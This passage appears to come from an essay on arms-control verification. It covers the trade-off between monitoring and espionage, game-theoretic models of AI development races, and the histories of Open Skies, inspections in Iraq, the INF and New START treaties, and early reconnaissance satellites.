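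The trade-off is severe when a monitor needs a great deal of access and when valuable secrets lie close to what it has to see. A ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb's core, requires visits to a few large plants that work slowly. A ban on turning that material into weapons could require visits to many military bases, because the work is small in scale and can pass for ordinary explosives testing. Inspectors learn little that is both new and harmful in a country where civilian firms own the relevant sites and newspapers report on the armed forces, but they may learn a lot where the army runs the sites and also keeps the government in power. Coe and Vaynman use this trade-off to explain why the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives.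 They warn that a demand for perfect transparency could have prevented any agreement.

When both states can arm and both must be monitored, a severe trade-off on either side is enough to prevent a deal. One remedy is a third party that reports only whether each state is complying. Both states must then trust that it is impartial and that the other's spies have not penetrated it.

### Better sensors raise the bar as well as detection

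Coe and Vaynman expect better sensing to help arms control, because a state that can see enough on its own does not need inspectors. They suggest that satellites and electronic interception help explain why most arms control agreements date from the second half of the twentieth century. The superpowers' first limits on missiles fit that account. However, the same satellites can also find targets for an attack.

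Suppose new sensors raise the watcher's detection rate from 0.80 to 0.90, just above the 0.88 that a closed deal requires. Suppose they also help it find the other state's forces, so that the conflict values move from 6 and 3.5 to 6.3 and 3.2. The other state's gain from arming then rises from 5 to 5.3, and the detection rate that a closed deal requires rises to about 0.94, so the watcher still cannot rely on satellites alone. Inspectors also become harder to admit, because the deal now fails if their visits add more than 0.03 to the watcher's conflict value, down from 0.06 before the new sensors.

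This calculation keeps the state's conflict value after arming at 8.5, which assumes that the sensors can find its old weapons but not its new ones. If the sensors work equally well against both, and that value falls to 8.2, the gain from arming returns to 5 and the requirement to 0.88. On this reasoning, the most dangerous sensors expose the forces a rival has but not the ones it could build. For example, a state whose missile trucks are easy to find has a stronger reason to build submarines.

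False alarms matter more than the original model suggests. Coe and Vaynman leave them out, noting that a modest rate would not change the nature of their results, though a higher rate would make deals harder to sustain. In the example, if any alarm, true or false, ends the deal permanently, a false alarm in 1 percent of periods raises the necessary detection rate from 0.88 to 0.98. Above about 1.2 percent, no detection rate is high enough to sustain the deal. Software that scans thousands of images a day will produce some false alarms, so a government that relies on it needs a way to investigate an alarm before acting on it.

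In a 2021 article, Vaynman applies the trade-off to small satellites, drones, AI and digital additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), examining how each affects what a state can see on its own, how well a monitor can demonstrate control over the information it collects, and how easily the watched state can hide. In the model's terms, small satellites increase detection without consent, but their owner cannot prove that it looked only at treaty sites. A drone flying an agreed route with an agreed camera could provide that proof. AI increases detection by sorting images faster, but it may also help the watched state design better decoys. It also makes control harder to demonstrate, because a monitor that hands back the raw data may keep whatever its software has already inferred.

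Some proposals aim to improve detection without on-site inspectors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* describes how to verify nuclear limits by remote sensing, with what it calls "Cooperative Technical Means." Russia opposed intrusive inspections, and the federation judged that a successor as thorough as New START was unlikely in the near term. Its framework aims to detect a significant buildup, a looser standard than an exact count. This fits the model, in which there is little temptation to commit a modest violation, so less monitoring is needed.

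Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, doubts that better analysis will make agreements easier overall. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes a loop in which the watched state supplies fewer records because it fears what a rival's software might infer from harmless-looking ones. This leaves the watcher less certain, so it asks for more access, which increases the fear. Stored data make this worse, since the watched state must also consider what future software might extract from them. In the worked example, a stronger sensor narrowed the room for a deal, which supports part of this argument. But the outcome depends on whether detection or exploitation grows faster, and Daley gives no measure of either.

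### Telling military from civilian use

How much access a monitor needs depends partly on whether the weapon resembles something peaceful. Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, describe this with two properties that Daley applies to AI. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use of a technology from civilian use. (Jervis used the idea to contrast offensive and defensive forces instead.) Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. With poor distinguishability, a deal requires more monitoring, and with high integration, inspectors may see more unrelated secrets.

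Missiles in silos pose the fewest problems for monitoring because they are easy to tell from civilian rockets and have few uses. Civilian and military nuclear plants are hard to tell apart because the same equipment can make reactor fuel or bomb material, but they are separate from most other military activity, so states have accepted intrusive inspections of them. Navies and merchant fleets are everywhere, so inspecting shipyards would reveal a great deal, but observers can recognize a battleship by its guns and armor without an inspection.

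The hardest technologies to limit by agreement are widely used and have military and civilian uses that are difficult to tell apart. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to disable it, and by the 1980s satellites served many branches of the armed forces and the economy. American and Soviet negotiators tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit antisatellite weapons, and failed each time. Biotechnology is similar. Daley gives the example of a fermenter that might produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon.

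These properties can change without better sensors. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for spacecraft and missiles, so an observer could not easily tell the two programs apart. By the early 1970s analysts could, largely because the missiles stood in hardened silos while the space rockets were larger and flew from well-known pads. An agreement could require such a difference, for example by making each side keep certain weapons at separate sites.

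Daley places the large computing clusters used to train AI between missile silos and biotechnology. The clusters are big, use a lot of electricity and depend on a few chip suppliers, but one cluster may serve researchers, customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. If states can't limit such a technology, they may still be able to limit particular uses of it, but a monitor would learn of a violation only after the harmful use had occurred.

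### Doubt about the rival's motives

Coe and Vaynman assume that each state knows the other's costs and gains and is unsure only of what the other is doing. In her book, Vaynman considers uncertainty about whether the rival wants to cheat at all. She argues that this uncertainty can make agreements more likely, though most political scientists associate uncertainty with war. She reasons that a state needs no formal agreement if it is sure of its rival's goodwill, and sees no point in one if it is sure of its rival's bad faith.

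Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state if its rival complies. If the rival cheats, the state loses 20 with no monitoring, 8 if the two exchange reports about their own forces, and 1 if inspectors catch the violation early. Exchanging reports lowers the state's payoff by 0.5 whether or not the rival cheats, and inspections lower it by 2 because they take money and expose secrets.

| Chance that the rival complies | Restraint without monitoring | Self-reporting | Inspections | Best choice |
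|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.3 | 7.9 | Informal restraint |
| 85% | 5.5 | 6.8 | 6.4 | Agreement with self-reporting |
| 50% | −5.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | Agreement with inspections |
| 10% | −17.0 | −6.7 | −1.9 | No agreement |

Vaynman describes a state that moves from the first row to the second as hedging. It trusted its rival but has begun to have doubts, and now wants a written agreement. A state that moves from the last row to the third is taking what she calls the risking path, since it now sees some possibility of success but wants strong protection. Vaynman argues that political upheaval inside the rival state, such as a new leader or public unrest, often causes both shifts. American and Soviet officials each had reason to doubt the other's intentions when they concluded the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987.

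If the argument is right, a government that becomes sure of a rival's hostility will not sign an agreement, though it might have signed while still in doubt. Better intelligence can therefore make agreement less likely, even if it reveals nothing about targets. But upheaval can also frighten a neighbor into arming, and Vaynman claims only that it makes agreements more likely on average.

### Races in which nobody can respond

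In a technology race neither side has agreed to stop, and the technology may be dangerous if a hurried developer neglects safety. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its technology works without disaster. The teams' enmity ranges from 0, when a team is as happy for a rival to win as to win itself, to 1, when a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

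Armstrong and colleagues compared situations in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each team knows only its own, or every team knows all of them. They concluded that information increases the danger.

Suppose two teams have full enmity and capabilities between 0 and 1. If neither knows its own capability or the other's, each has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety by 0.01 raises a team's chance of winning by about one percentage point, which adds 0.01 times its safety level to its expected payoff. The cut also makes a victory 0.01 less safe, and since the team wins half the time, this lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain and loss are equal at a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent.

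If both teams' capabilities are public, the weaker team will accept almost any risk to win, because it considers losing as bad as a disaster. The stronger team can then be only as safe as its lead allows. It runs a 10 percent risk of disaster with a lead of 0.9 and a 90 percent risk with a lead of 0.1. The average lead between two randomly drawn capabilities is one-third, so the average risk is 67 percent.

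The same rules give these results for three versions of the two-team race:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities up to 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Capabilities up to 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Capabilities up to 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in each row, but laboratories and governments have some idea of their own strength, so the last two columns are the relevant comparison for transparency between rivals. Learning the other side's capability leaves the risk unchanged in the first race, raises it in the second and lowers it in the third. When the teams are less hostile, a leader with a comfortable margin can take full precautions, because a trailing team would rather lose safely than take the risks needed to win. Mutual knowledge is most dangerous when bitter rivals learn that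 they are nearly level.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the case where everyone knows everyone's capabilities. It allows for firms that would rather see a competitor win than suffer a disaster, perhaps because the first to succeed gains only a modest advantage or because a disaster would damage the wider economy. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2024) also studied how incomplete information about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety, with races between states in mind.

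The result of *Racing to the Precipice* depends on the assumption that each team chooses its safety level once, before it can see how the others behave. A team that learns its rival's strength can use this only to choose how much risk to take. It cannot offer to slow down if the rival does, or speed up if the rival breaks that agreement.

### Races in which rivals watch and respond

Two papers from 2026 model firms that respond to each other, and in both, better information about a rival tends to reduce the danger. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms developing a hazardous technology decide when to stop. If the risk of disaster is high compared with the profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops too. When each can immediately see what the other does, a firm that stops gives up very little, since its rival has a reason to follow. With imperfect monitoring, the race becomes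 a war of attrition, in which each firm holds out in the hope that the other will stop first. If the risk of disaster is 10 percent a year, holding out for two years creates a 19 percent chance of disaster, although both firms would have preferred to stop together at the start.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that develop their technology at any rate between zero (pausing) and one (racing) and can change that rate at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate in between. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and the risk grows with the size of its lead. A pause therefore removes the danger only once safety research catches up. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, and a disaster ends the profits of both.

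Suppose two firms start level with safety, which advances at 40 percent of full speed, and any lead over safety brings the same yearly risk of disaster. The firms discount future profits at 10 percent a year, and their profits grow by 5 percent a year if both race. If both keep pace with safety instead, each expects 12.5 times its current yearly profit. Racing forever is worth only 10 times that profit if the yearly risk of disaster is 5 percent, but about 14 times if the risk is 2 percent, in which case both firms prefer to race. Racing and keeping pace with safety are worth the same when the risk is 3 percent.

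Two firms may both prefer pacing and still race. If one expects the other to race regardless, it would lose profit by pausing and still not keep the technology from getting ahead of safety research. Fudenberg and Koh find that at low risk only racing is stable, at high risk only pacing is, and in between either can be, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Faster safety research widens the range in which pacing is stable, but racing remains possible even when safety research advances almost as fast as the technology.

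Pacing is stable in Fudenberg and Koh's model because each firm can see a breach and respond to it, so they also consider a version in which some progress is hidden. In that version, a firm's internal capabilities become visible, profitable and risky only when the firm deploys them, after a fixed lag. If safety advances at 40 percent of full speed and the lag is six months, a firm that secretly races gains a lead equal to 0.3 years of full-speed progress before its rival notices. If the lag is a year, the lead is 0.6 years. The longer the lag, the more a firm gains by breaking the understanding, and the harder pacing is to sustain. A firm may also suspect hidden progress where there is none, which gives it a reason to race as a precaution.

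Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that undeployed technology brings no risk is open to question. If a company's unreleased models can cause harm while its own staff use them, secrecy hides some of the danger as well as the breach. They also assume that firms care only about their own profits, which makes restraint harder to sustain than if firms counted harm to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh think their results may apply to competition between the United States and China, but governments may value a lead for reasons other than profit.

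The contrast with *Racing to the Precipice* comes from both what each side learns and when it can act. Armstrong and colleagues asked what happens when teams learn how strong their rivals are. *Racing to Ruin* and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* concern whether a rival has slowed down, which each side needs to know for a promise like "I will stop if you do" to work. Two nearly level rivals could therefore have good reason to let each other confirm that a pause is under way while keeping the details of their capabilities private.

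None of these race models includes an attack. In them, seeing into a rival's laboratory can change how fast a developer works but can't help it steal or destroy anything, so they lack the security requirement in Coe and Vaynman's model. This is a serious gap when the rivals are states. Fudenberg and Koh cite two proposals, from Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) and the AI Futures Project (2026), in which the threat of sabotaging a rival's data centers helps sustain cooperation over AI. Under such an arrangement, knowing a data center's location would help a state both check for a forbidden project and target the site.

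### What the models cannot show

Nobody can measure the quantities in these models well enough to predict a particular negotiation. In the example, a deal is possible if inspectors raise the watcher's conflict value to 6.05 but not if they raise it to 6.10, and no general staff can estimate the value of a war to within 1 percent. The models are better at showing which assumption an argument depends on and the direction of an effect, for instance that faster reaction lowers the detection rate a deal requires.

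The model also treats each state as one person who knows exactly how much risk it can accept. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismology could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each number reflected a political judgment, not a seismological one, about how much doubt a government could accept. Opponents of an agreement can also raise the standard each time negotiators get close to meeting it. In the model, the necessary detection rate is a fixed number that both sides can calculate, so nobody gains by arguing over it.

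The historical evidence for the trade-off also needs care. Coe and Vaynman test their model on Iraq, the arms competition between the world wars and the Cold War, and note that these arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the cases, not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. A government may cite the danger of espionage when it simply does not want a limit on its arms. Distinguishing a real fear of espionage from a pretext requires evidence of what officials told each other in private, and of whether they accepted inspections once the danger to their secrets had fallen.

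## The record of overflight and on-site inspection

Officials' papers sometimes record what they feared an inspector would learn. The papers from a summit in Geneva in July 1955 are unusually frank.

### Eisenhower's offer and the Soviet refusal

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed at Geneva in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union give each other "a complete blueprint of our military establishments" and let each other's aircraft photograph whatever they chose. His *Statement on Disarmament Presented at the Geneva Conference* (1955) describes the plan, soon known as Open Skies, as a guard against surprise attack and a first step toward disarmament under inspection.

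The Open Skies idea came from experts whom Nelson Rockefeller, a presidential assistant, had gathered at the Quantico marine base in Virginia. According to *Open Skies* (Boulden, 1990), they believed that the United States led the Soviet Union in most kinds of military power but might lose its lead within five years. They wanted an offer that would test whether Soviet leaders were serious about disarmament. If Moscow failed the test, Washington could spend heavily to stay ahead. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles was the last senior adviser to agree, and he did so because he thought the offer was dramatic and posed no risk to the United States.

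Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador in Moscow, took notes at the delegates' buffet that evening. His *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955) records Nikita Khrushchev's reaction as "100 percent negative." Khrushchev thought the flights would only help each side's intelligence services confirm the fragments of information they already had. Eisenhower told Marshal Georgy Zhukov that during the war he would have given a great many rubles for good aerial photographs of the enemy's positions. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed, but said this was true in wartime. Eisenhower answered that in peacetime the same knowledge would reassure both sides against surprise attack.

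Both arguments were sound. In 1955 the superpowers relied mainly on bombers to deliver nuclear weapons, and bombers need large, fixed airfields. Photographs showing that a rival's bombers were not preparing to attack would also have shown where to bomb them, and that knowledge would have stayed useful for years.

The Soviet Union had more to lose from overflight than the United States did. Anyone could find many American bases on a road map, while the Soviet government kept much of its military geography secret and, as the weaker side, had weaknesses to hide. A week after the summit, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson told the National Security Council that governments would be less afraid once they knew where a possible enemy kept its forces. The Soviet Union objected to roughly that, an enemy learning where its forces were. The minutes, the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at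 the 256th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955), also record Senator William Knowland's worry that hundreds of Soviet planes could drop nuclear bombs during their "peaceful" flights. Dulles replied that the plan might need relatively few planes.

Moscow gave other reasons too. Boulden reports that Soviet officials objected that the proposal included no arms reductions and left out American bases abroad. In August the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, argued that aerial photography would not work because both countries were so large that either could hide anything. His argument and the charge of espionage can both be true, because aerial photographs could show airfields but miss a few dozen bombs in a warehouse. Eisenhower himself told the summit that nobody had found an inspection method that could make certain of eliminating nuclear weapons. Moscow therefore had reason to expect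 that the flights would reveal targets but do little to verify disarmament.

Khrushchev also called the offer propaganda, and the Quantico experts had designed it so that a refusal would be useful. But Dulles privately urged the council not to treat it as a stunt, and in August the United States added the ground observation posts that Moscow had proposed in May. The UN General Assembly backed the plan by 56 votes to 7. In 1956 the United States suggested a trial in an area of 20,000 to 30,000 square miles with no sensitive installations. This would have removed most of the espionage risk, yet the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, objected that the plan contained no disarmament. Fear of spying was probably a real reason for the Soviet refusal, but it was not the only one.

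Missiles soon weakened the case for the plan. In 1958 an American panel, whose report the National Security Archive has published, concluded that observation alone gave very inadequate protection against a massive surprise attack, particularly one by missiles. The panel thought observation would be more useful for avoiding an accidental war that began with one side misreading the other's intentions.

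### How the 1992 treaty limited what the flights revealed

President George H. W. Bush revived the idea in May 1989. In November 1991, weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved, its negotiators agreed that all of a country's territory would be open to observation. Twenty-five states signed the Treaty on Open Skies in March 1992, and it took effect on 1 January 2002. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence and Security Implications of the Treaty on Open Skies* (1993) describes how the treaty's rules kept the flights useful for reassurance while limiting their other uses.

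| Rule | Details | Protection for the observed state |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas | Up to 42 flights a year over the United States, and 42 over Russia and Belarus together | An average of one flight every nine days, too few to track moving forces |
| Notice | 72 hours before the aircraft arrives, then 24 hours between delivery of the flight plan and takeoff | Time to move or cover equipment |
| Resolution | 30 centimeters for cameras, 50 for infrared, 3 meters for radar | Images that distinguish a tank from a truck but not one model of tank from another |
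| Route | No circling over one point | No prolonged watch on a single site |
| Observers aboard | At least two monitors and an interpreter from the observed state | A chance to catch low flying or misuse of a sensor |
| Shared data | A copy for the observed state, and copies for sale to every other party | Knowledge of exactly what the observer saw |

The resolution limits came from bargaining over particular military uses. NATO wanted cameras that could distinguish a tank from a truck, so that European states could count armored vehicles east of the Urals, where inspectors under the treaty on conventional forces in Europe could not go. A tank seven meters long spans about 23 of the smallest details a camera can resolve at 30 centimeters, but only about two with the 3-meter radar. The Soviet Union at first wanted no radar, then offered 10 meters, and finally accepted 3. The United States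 did not want a sharper radar either, because the sensors had to be available to every party and it feared exporting the technology. NATO also wanted infrared images at 30 centimeters, but the Soviet Union argued that images that sharp would help an observer plan an attack. The two sides settled on 50 centimeters and barred infrared sensors for the treaty's first three years unless the observed state agreed to their use.

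Other rules guarded against hidden equipment. The observed state could search the aircraft before the flight or require the visitors to use one of its own, which would remove the risk of concealed radio receivers. Crews could not transmit data in flight and had to seal it in containers afterward. The American government planned to warn military sites and defense contractors about each flight so they could move things indoors. These measures could not hide a factory or a runway, and the committee conceded that the flights could yield some information useful for targeting.

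Because of these limits, the committee expected the United States, which had much better satellites, to learn little from the flights. The chief American negotiator, John Hawes, testified that the flights would mainly benefit the many parties with no satellites of their own. The first allocation assigned 28 flights over Russia and Belarus and four over the United States. The Wilson Quarterly (2021) adds that the shared images were tamper-proof, so states could show them to each other as evidence of a violation. The Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance* also lists familiarity from flying together as one of the treaty's aims.

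### Disputes and withdrawals

The parties made more than 1,500 flights after 2002, or about 80 a year, and argued about the rules for most of that time. One of two long disputes that Davis describes in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies* began in 2010, when Russia barred flights within 10 kilometers of its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions of Georgia that it recognizes as independent. The treaty forbids flights that close to the border of a state that is not a party, so accepting the ban meant accepting that the regions were states. Georgia closed its airspace to Russian flights in 2012, and in 2018 the dispute prevented agreement on quotas, so no regular flights took place that year.

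The other dispute concerned Kaliningrad, a heavily armed Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. In 2014 Russia limited flights there to 500 kilometers in total, claiming that a Polish flight had endangered civil aviation. The United States responded in 2017 by limiting flights over Hawaii and ending overnight stays at two American air bases. In 2019 Russia refused to let a Canadian and American flight pass over a military exercise, though the treaty was supposed to open such events to view. In February 2020 it allowed a flight of 505 kilometers over Kaliningrad, but by then the Trump administration had been threatening for months to leave the treaty.

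The United States announced its withdrawal in May 2020 and left on 22 November. According to The Moscow Times' *The Open Skies Treaty* (2021), the administration accused Russia of using flights to target "critical infrastructure" in the United States and Europe. Bridges and power plants cannot move, so a day's warning does not protect them. But Russia already had imaging satellites, and the Senate committee had judged in 1993 that only some of the treaty's sensors might give it new insights. American politics probably mattered more to the decision. Davis notes that the State Department's public compliance reports from 2005 to 2017 expressed serious concerns but never formally found Russia in violation. The 2018 report was the first to do so, and also the first drafted entirely under President Trump.

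Russia then demanded that the remaining parties promise in writing not to pass images of Russia to the United States and to allow flights over American bases in Europe. Graef reports in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* that 16 European states rejected the ultimatum on 30 December 2020. The Biden administration told Moscow in May 2021 that it would not rejoin, and Russia left on 18 December. American satellites could photograph Russia even if the allies shared no images, so Russia probably objected less to the exposure of secrets than to losing its own flights over the United States while Washington might still see the allies' images.

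The treaty remains in force, though Russia's departure removed much of its purpose. NTI's *Treaty on Open Skies* lists 33 ratifications and two withdrawals, while Graef counts 32 remaining parties. Almost a third of all flights had gone over Russia and Belarus, and Canada had made more than half of its flights there. NATO members do not fly over each other, and Finland and Sweden have joined the alliance since 2022. Ukraine, one of the few places left to observe, has been at war. At the end of 2021 the parties had not agreed on quotas for 2022. Only eight states had certified aircraft with sensors, and one of them, Bulgaria, had stopped flying.

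### Where states refused inspectors and where they admitted them

Inspectors on the ground can learn much more than aerial photographs show. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to Iraq to make sure it gave up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had suspended these programs by 1996 but kept obstructing visits. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, argue that it did so because the inspectors would also have learned how Saddam Hussein was protected. Almost all the obstructed visits were to sites connected with his safety. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office, which concealed the weapons programs, also ran his bodyguard.

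During the inspections in Iraq, the United States was trying to overthrow Saddam. The CIA had placed agents on inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although some intelligence analysts pointed to concern for the regime's survival as a motive.

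Iraq also acted in bad faith. It hid much of its biological program until Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995, and it planned to resume its weapons work once sanctions ended. But hidden weapons cannot explain why Iraq kept obstructing inspectors after it had none left. Koblentz found no evidence for another common explanation, that Saddam wanted Iran to believe he still had them. Coe and Vaynman go further and conclude that without the danger to the regime, Iraq would have admitted the inspectors and avoided the 2003 war. That is harder to accept, because an American government that wanted Saddam gone might have found other reasons to act.

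Between the world wars, the great powers limited warships without inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear of a new one. It expected to detect large violations, but small ones were harder to see, and several Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the agreed 10,000 tons. The limits held down spending on big ships until the mid-1930s.

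Armies and air forces were different because conscripts and civilian aircraft factories could quickly be turned to war. Limiting them would have required inspectors, and Allied supervision of Germany after 1919 had shown that inspection could work. Britain refused inspection because it would have revealed how few supplies the country had. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks were dangerously low, which was tolerable only while other countries did not know. British ministers worried most about France, a friendly power, which might stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The United States feared that Japan would learn too much about the defenses of the Philippines.

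These fears are well documented, but they were not the only obstacle. Germany demanded equal treatment, while France wanted Germany to remain weaker. Inspectors could have counted Germany's soldiers, but that would not have settled how many it should be allowed to have. Germany walked out of the general disarmament conference in October 1933.

The clearest comparison is between two rounds of talks on intermediate-range missiles. The missiles' launchers could move at night, so satellites could not count the missiles reliably. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere." Soviet officials feared that inspectors at missile plants would learn the number and design of missiles that the treaty would still permit. American officials concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth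 technology, radar and manufacturing methods. The CIA recommended dropping inspections.

In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States asked for continuous access to only one missile plant. It also devised a sensor for the factory gate that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. The Soviet leadership decided that its generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The result was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Regular inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile, which Russia denied, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

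Politics is a rival explanation here too. The first round ended when Soviet negotiators walked out over the arrival of new American missiles in Europe, not over inspection. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power between the rounds, wanted a treaty and so had reason to discount the generals' warnings. But inspection did delay the treaty in the second round, because the two sides were still arguing about it after they had settled the other main terms.

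### How New START's inspections ended

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. It allowed each side up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, during which inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads. The two governments exchanged detailed data twice a year and notified each other when missiles and bombers moved or changed status. They conducted 328 inspections and sent more than 25,000 notifications. Inspectors also saw the layout and routine of working nuclear bases.

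The two sides paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors, arguing that sanctions and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors from reaching the United States. On 21 February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, though Moscow promised to respect the numerical limits. He accused the West of helping Ukraine attack Russian strategic air bases and then asking to inspect them. Russia stopped sending data and notifications. The United States withheld its own half-yearly data in March, and in June it stopped notifying Russia of movements.

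Putin had a political reason to say this, since he wanted to pressure countries that were arming Ukraine, but his argument has some merit. Ukrainian drones had struck the bomber base at Engels in December 2022, and an inspector's description of a base is more useful when someone is attacking it, so the war had made the inspections more dangerous for Russia even though the rules had not changed.

For the last three years of New START, each government had to rely on its own intelligence. The United States judged that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. Inspections had previously helped settle such doubts. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the limits for another year, but the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a signed replacement.

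### How much a few cases can prove

Coe and Vaynman chose cases that differ in period, weapon and type of government, so that no single feature of the Cold War could explain the pattern. The two rounds of missile talks involve the same countries and weapons, which rules out many other causes. But Coe and Vaynman knew every outcome before they judged whether the danger from inspection had been severe or mild, and a scholar who knows that talks failed will tend to notice the memos that warned of spies.

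Documents written before the outcome are better evidence. They include the Admiralty's warning in 1932 and a 1951 CIA report, which noted that more thorough inspection would leave the Soviet Union less room for concealment but carry a greater risk of disclosing sensitive American information. There are fewer such records on the Soviet side, where evidence from the early Cold War comes mostly from public statements, in which officials had a strong incentive to mention espionage.

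Coe and Vaynman argue against blaming domestic politics for the rarity of arms control. They say hawks can block agreements only because governments refuse the thorough inspections that would satisfy them. The American exit from Open Skies suggests that even extensive inspection may not satisfy hawks, since the flights gave the United States a view of nearly all of Russia and the administration still withdrew over limits on flights at the country's edges. Coe and Vaynman also reject the explanation that leaders simply wanted nuclear superiority, arguing that such leaders should still have preferred to get it as cheaply as possible, through an agreement. But a government that expects to win an arms race has little reason to offer terms that its rival would accept.

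The cases also leave out inspections that officials considered but never proposed. If fear of exposure is as strong as Coe and Vaynman believe, it probably stopped many plans before there were any negotiations for historians to study.

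## The record of reconnaissance satellites

The United States took its first satellite photographs of the Soviet Union in August 1960, without asking Moscow's permission. After twelve failed missions, a secret program called Corona launched a spacecraft on 18 August, and an aircraft caught its film capsule the next day as it parachuted down. The mission photographed 1.65 million square miles, about a fifth of the country, according to *CORONA*, a short history by the National Reconnaissance Office. In September 1961, American intelligence cut its count of Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) by about three-quarters, and a White House adviser worked out how to destroy the smaller force.

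### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. In November, American analysts estimated that the Soviets might have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962. In a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, the journalist Fred Kaplan traced that number to an earlier scare about bombers. Air Force analysts had assumed that Moscow wanted to hit a long list of American targets and would need about 500 bombers. CIA economists then studied the tail numbers on photographed Soviet bombers and concluded that the factory was building them in batches of five, not ten. The Air Force dropped its bomber estimate but used the same figure of 500 for missiles.

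Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by announcing in February 1959 that the Soviet Union was mass-producing ICBMs. A CIA paper that June accepted the claim as fact.

In February 1960, U.S. intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by the middle of 1961, according to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. They based this partly on what Soviet planners would need to destroy American bomber bases. By August, according to the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, they still could not positively identify any operational launch site apart from the test range, and they gave three forecasts because they could not agree on one. The Army's intelligence chief objected that the failure to find sites was itself evidence, and that colleagues who dismissed it would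 overestimate the Soviet force.

The next table shows how many Soviet ICBM launchers American agencies expected. The August 1960 figures for mid-1961 come from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961).

| Date and source of estimate | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960, main estimate | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960, Air Force | 185 | 640 |
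| August 1960, CIA | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960, Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| August 1960, Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| June 1961, main estimate | 50–100 | No figure |
| September 1961, main estimate | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force | About 50 | About 250 |

The early Corona cameras had a resolution of 35 to 40 feet (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Corona Comes in From the Cold*), too coarse to show a missile. But the first Soviet ICBM was so cumbersome that it needed a large fixed complex, and analysts learned to recognize these complexes by comparing them with the test range. The September 1961 estimate, the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), lists five confirmed or possible ICBM complexes, two of them in places nobody had suspected. Many of the suspected sites were empty. The analysts concluded that Soviet leaders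 had built only a few of the cumbersome first missiles while developing a better one.

The cut took more than a year because, as Bird and Bird point out, the analysts had to prove a negative. One photograph can prove that a missile site exists, but someone who believes in a large hidden force can always claim that it is in areas the satellites have not yet covered. In September the Air Force still estimated about 50 launchers. The evidence also included a report that spring from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, that Khrushchev was bluffing. The Soviet Union in fact deployed its first type of ICBM at only one operational location.

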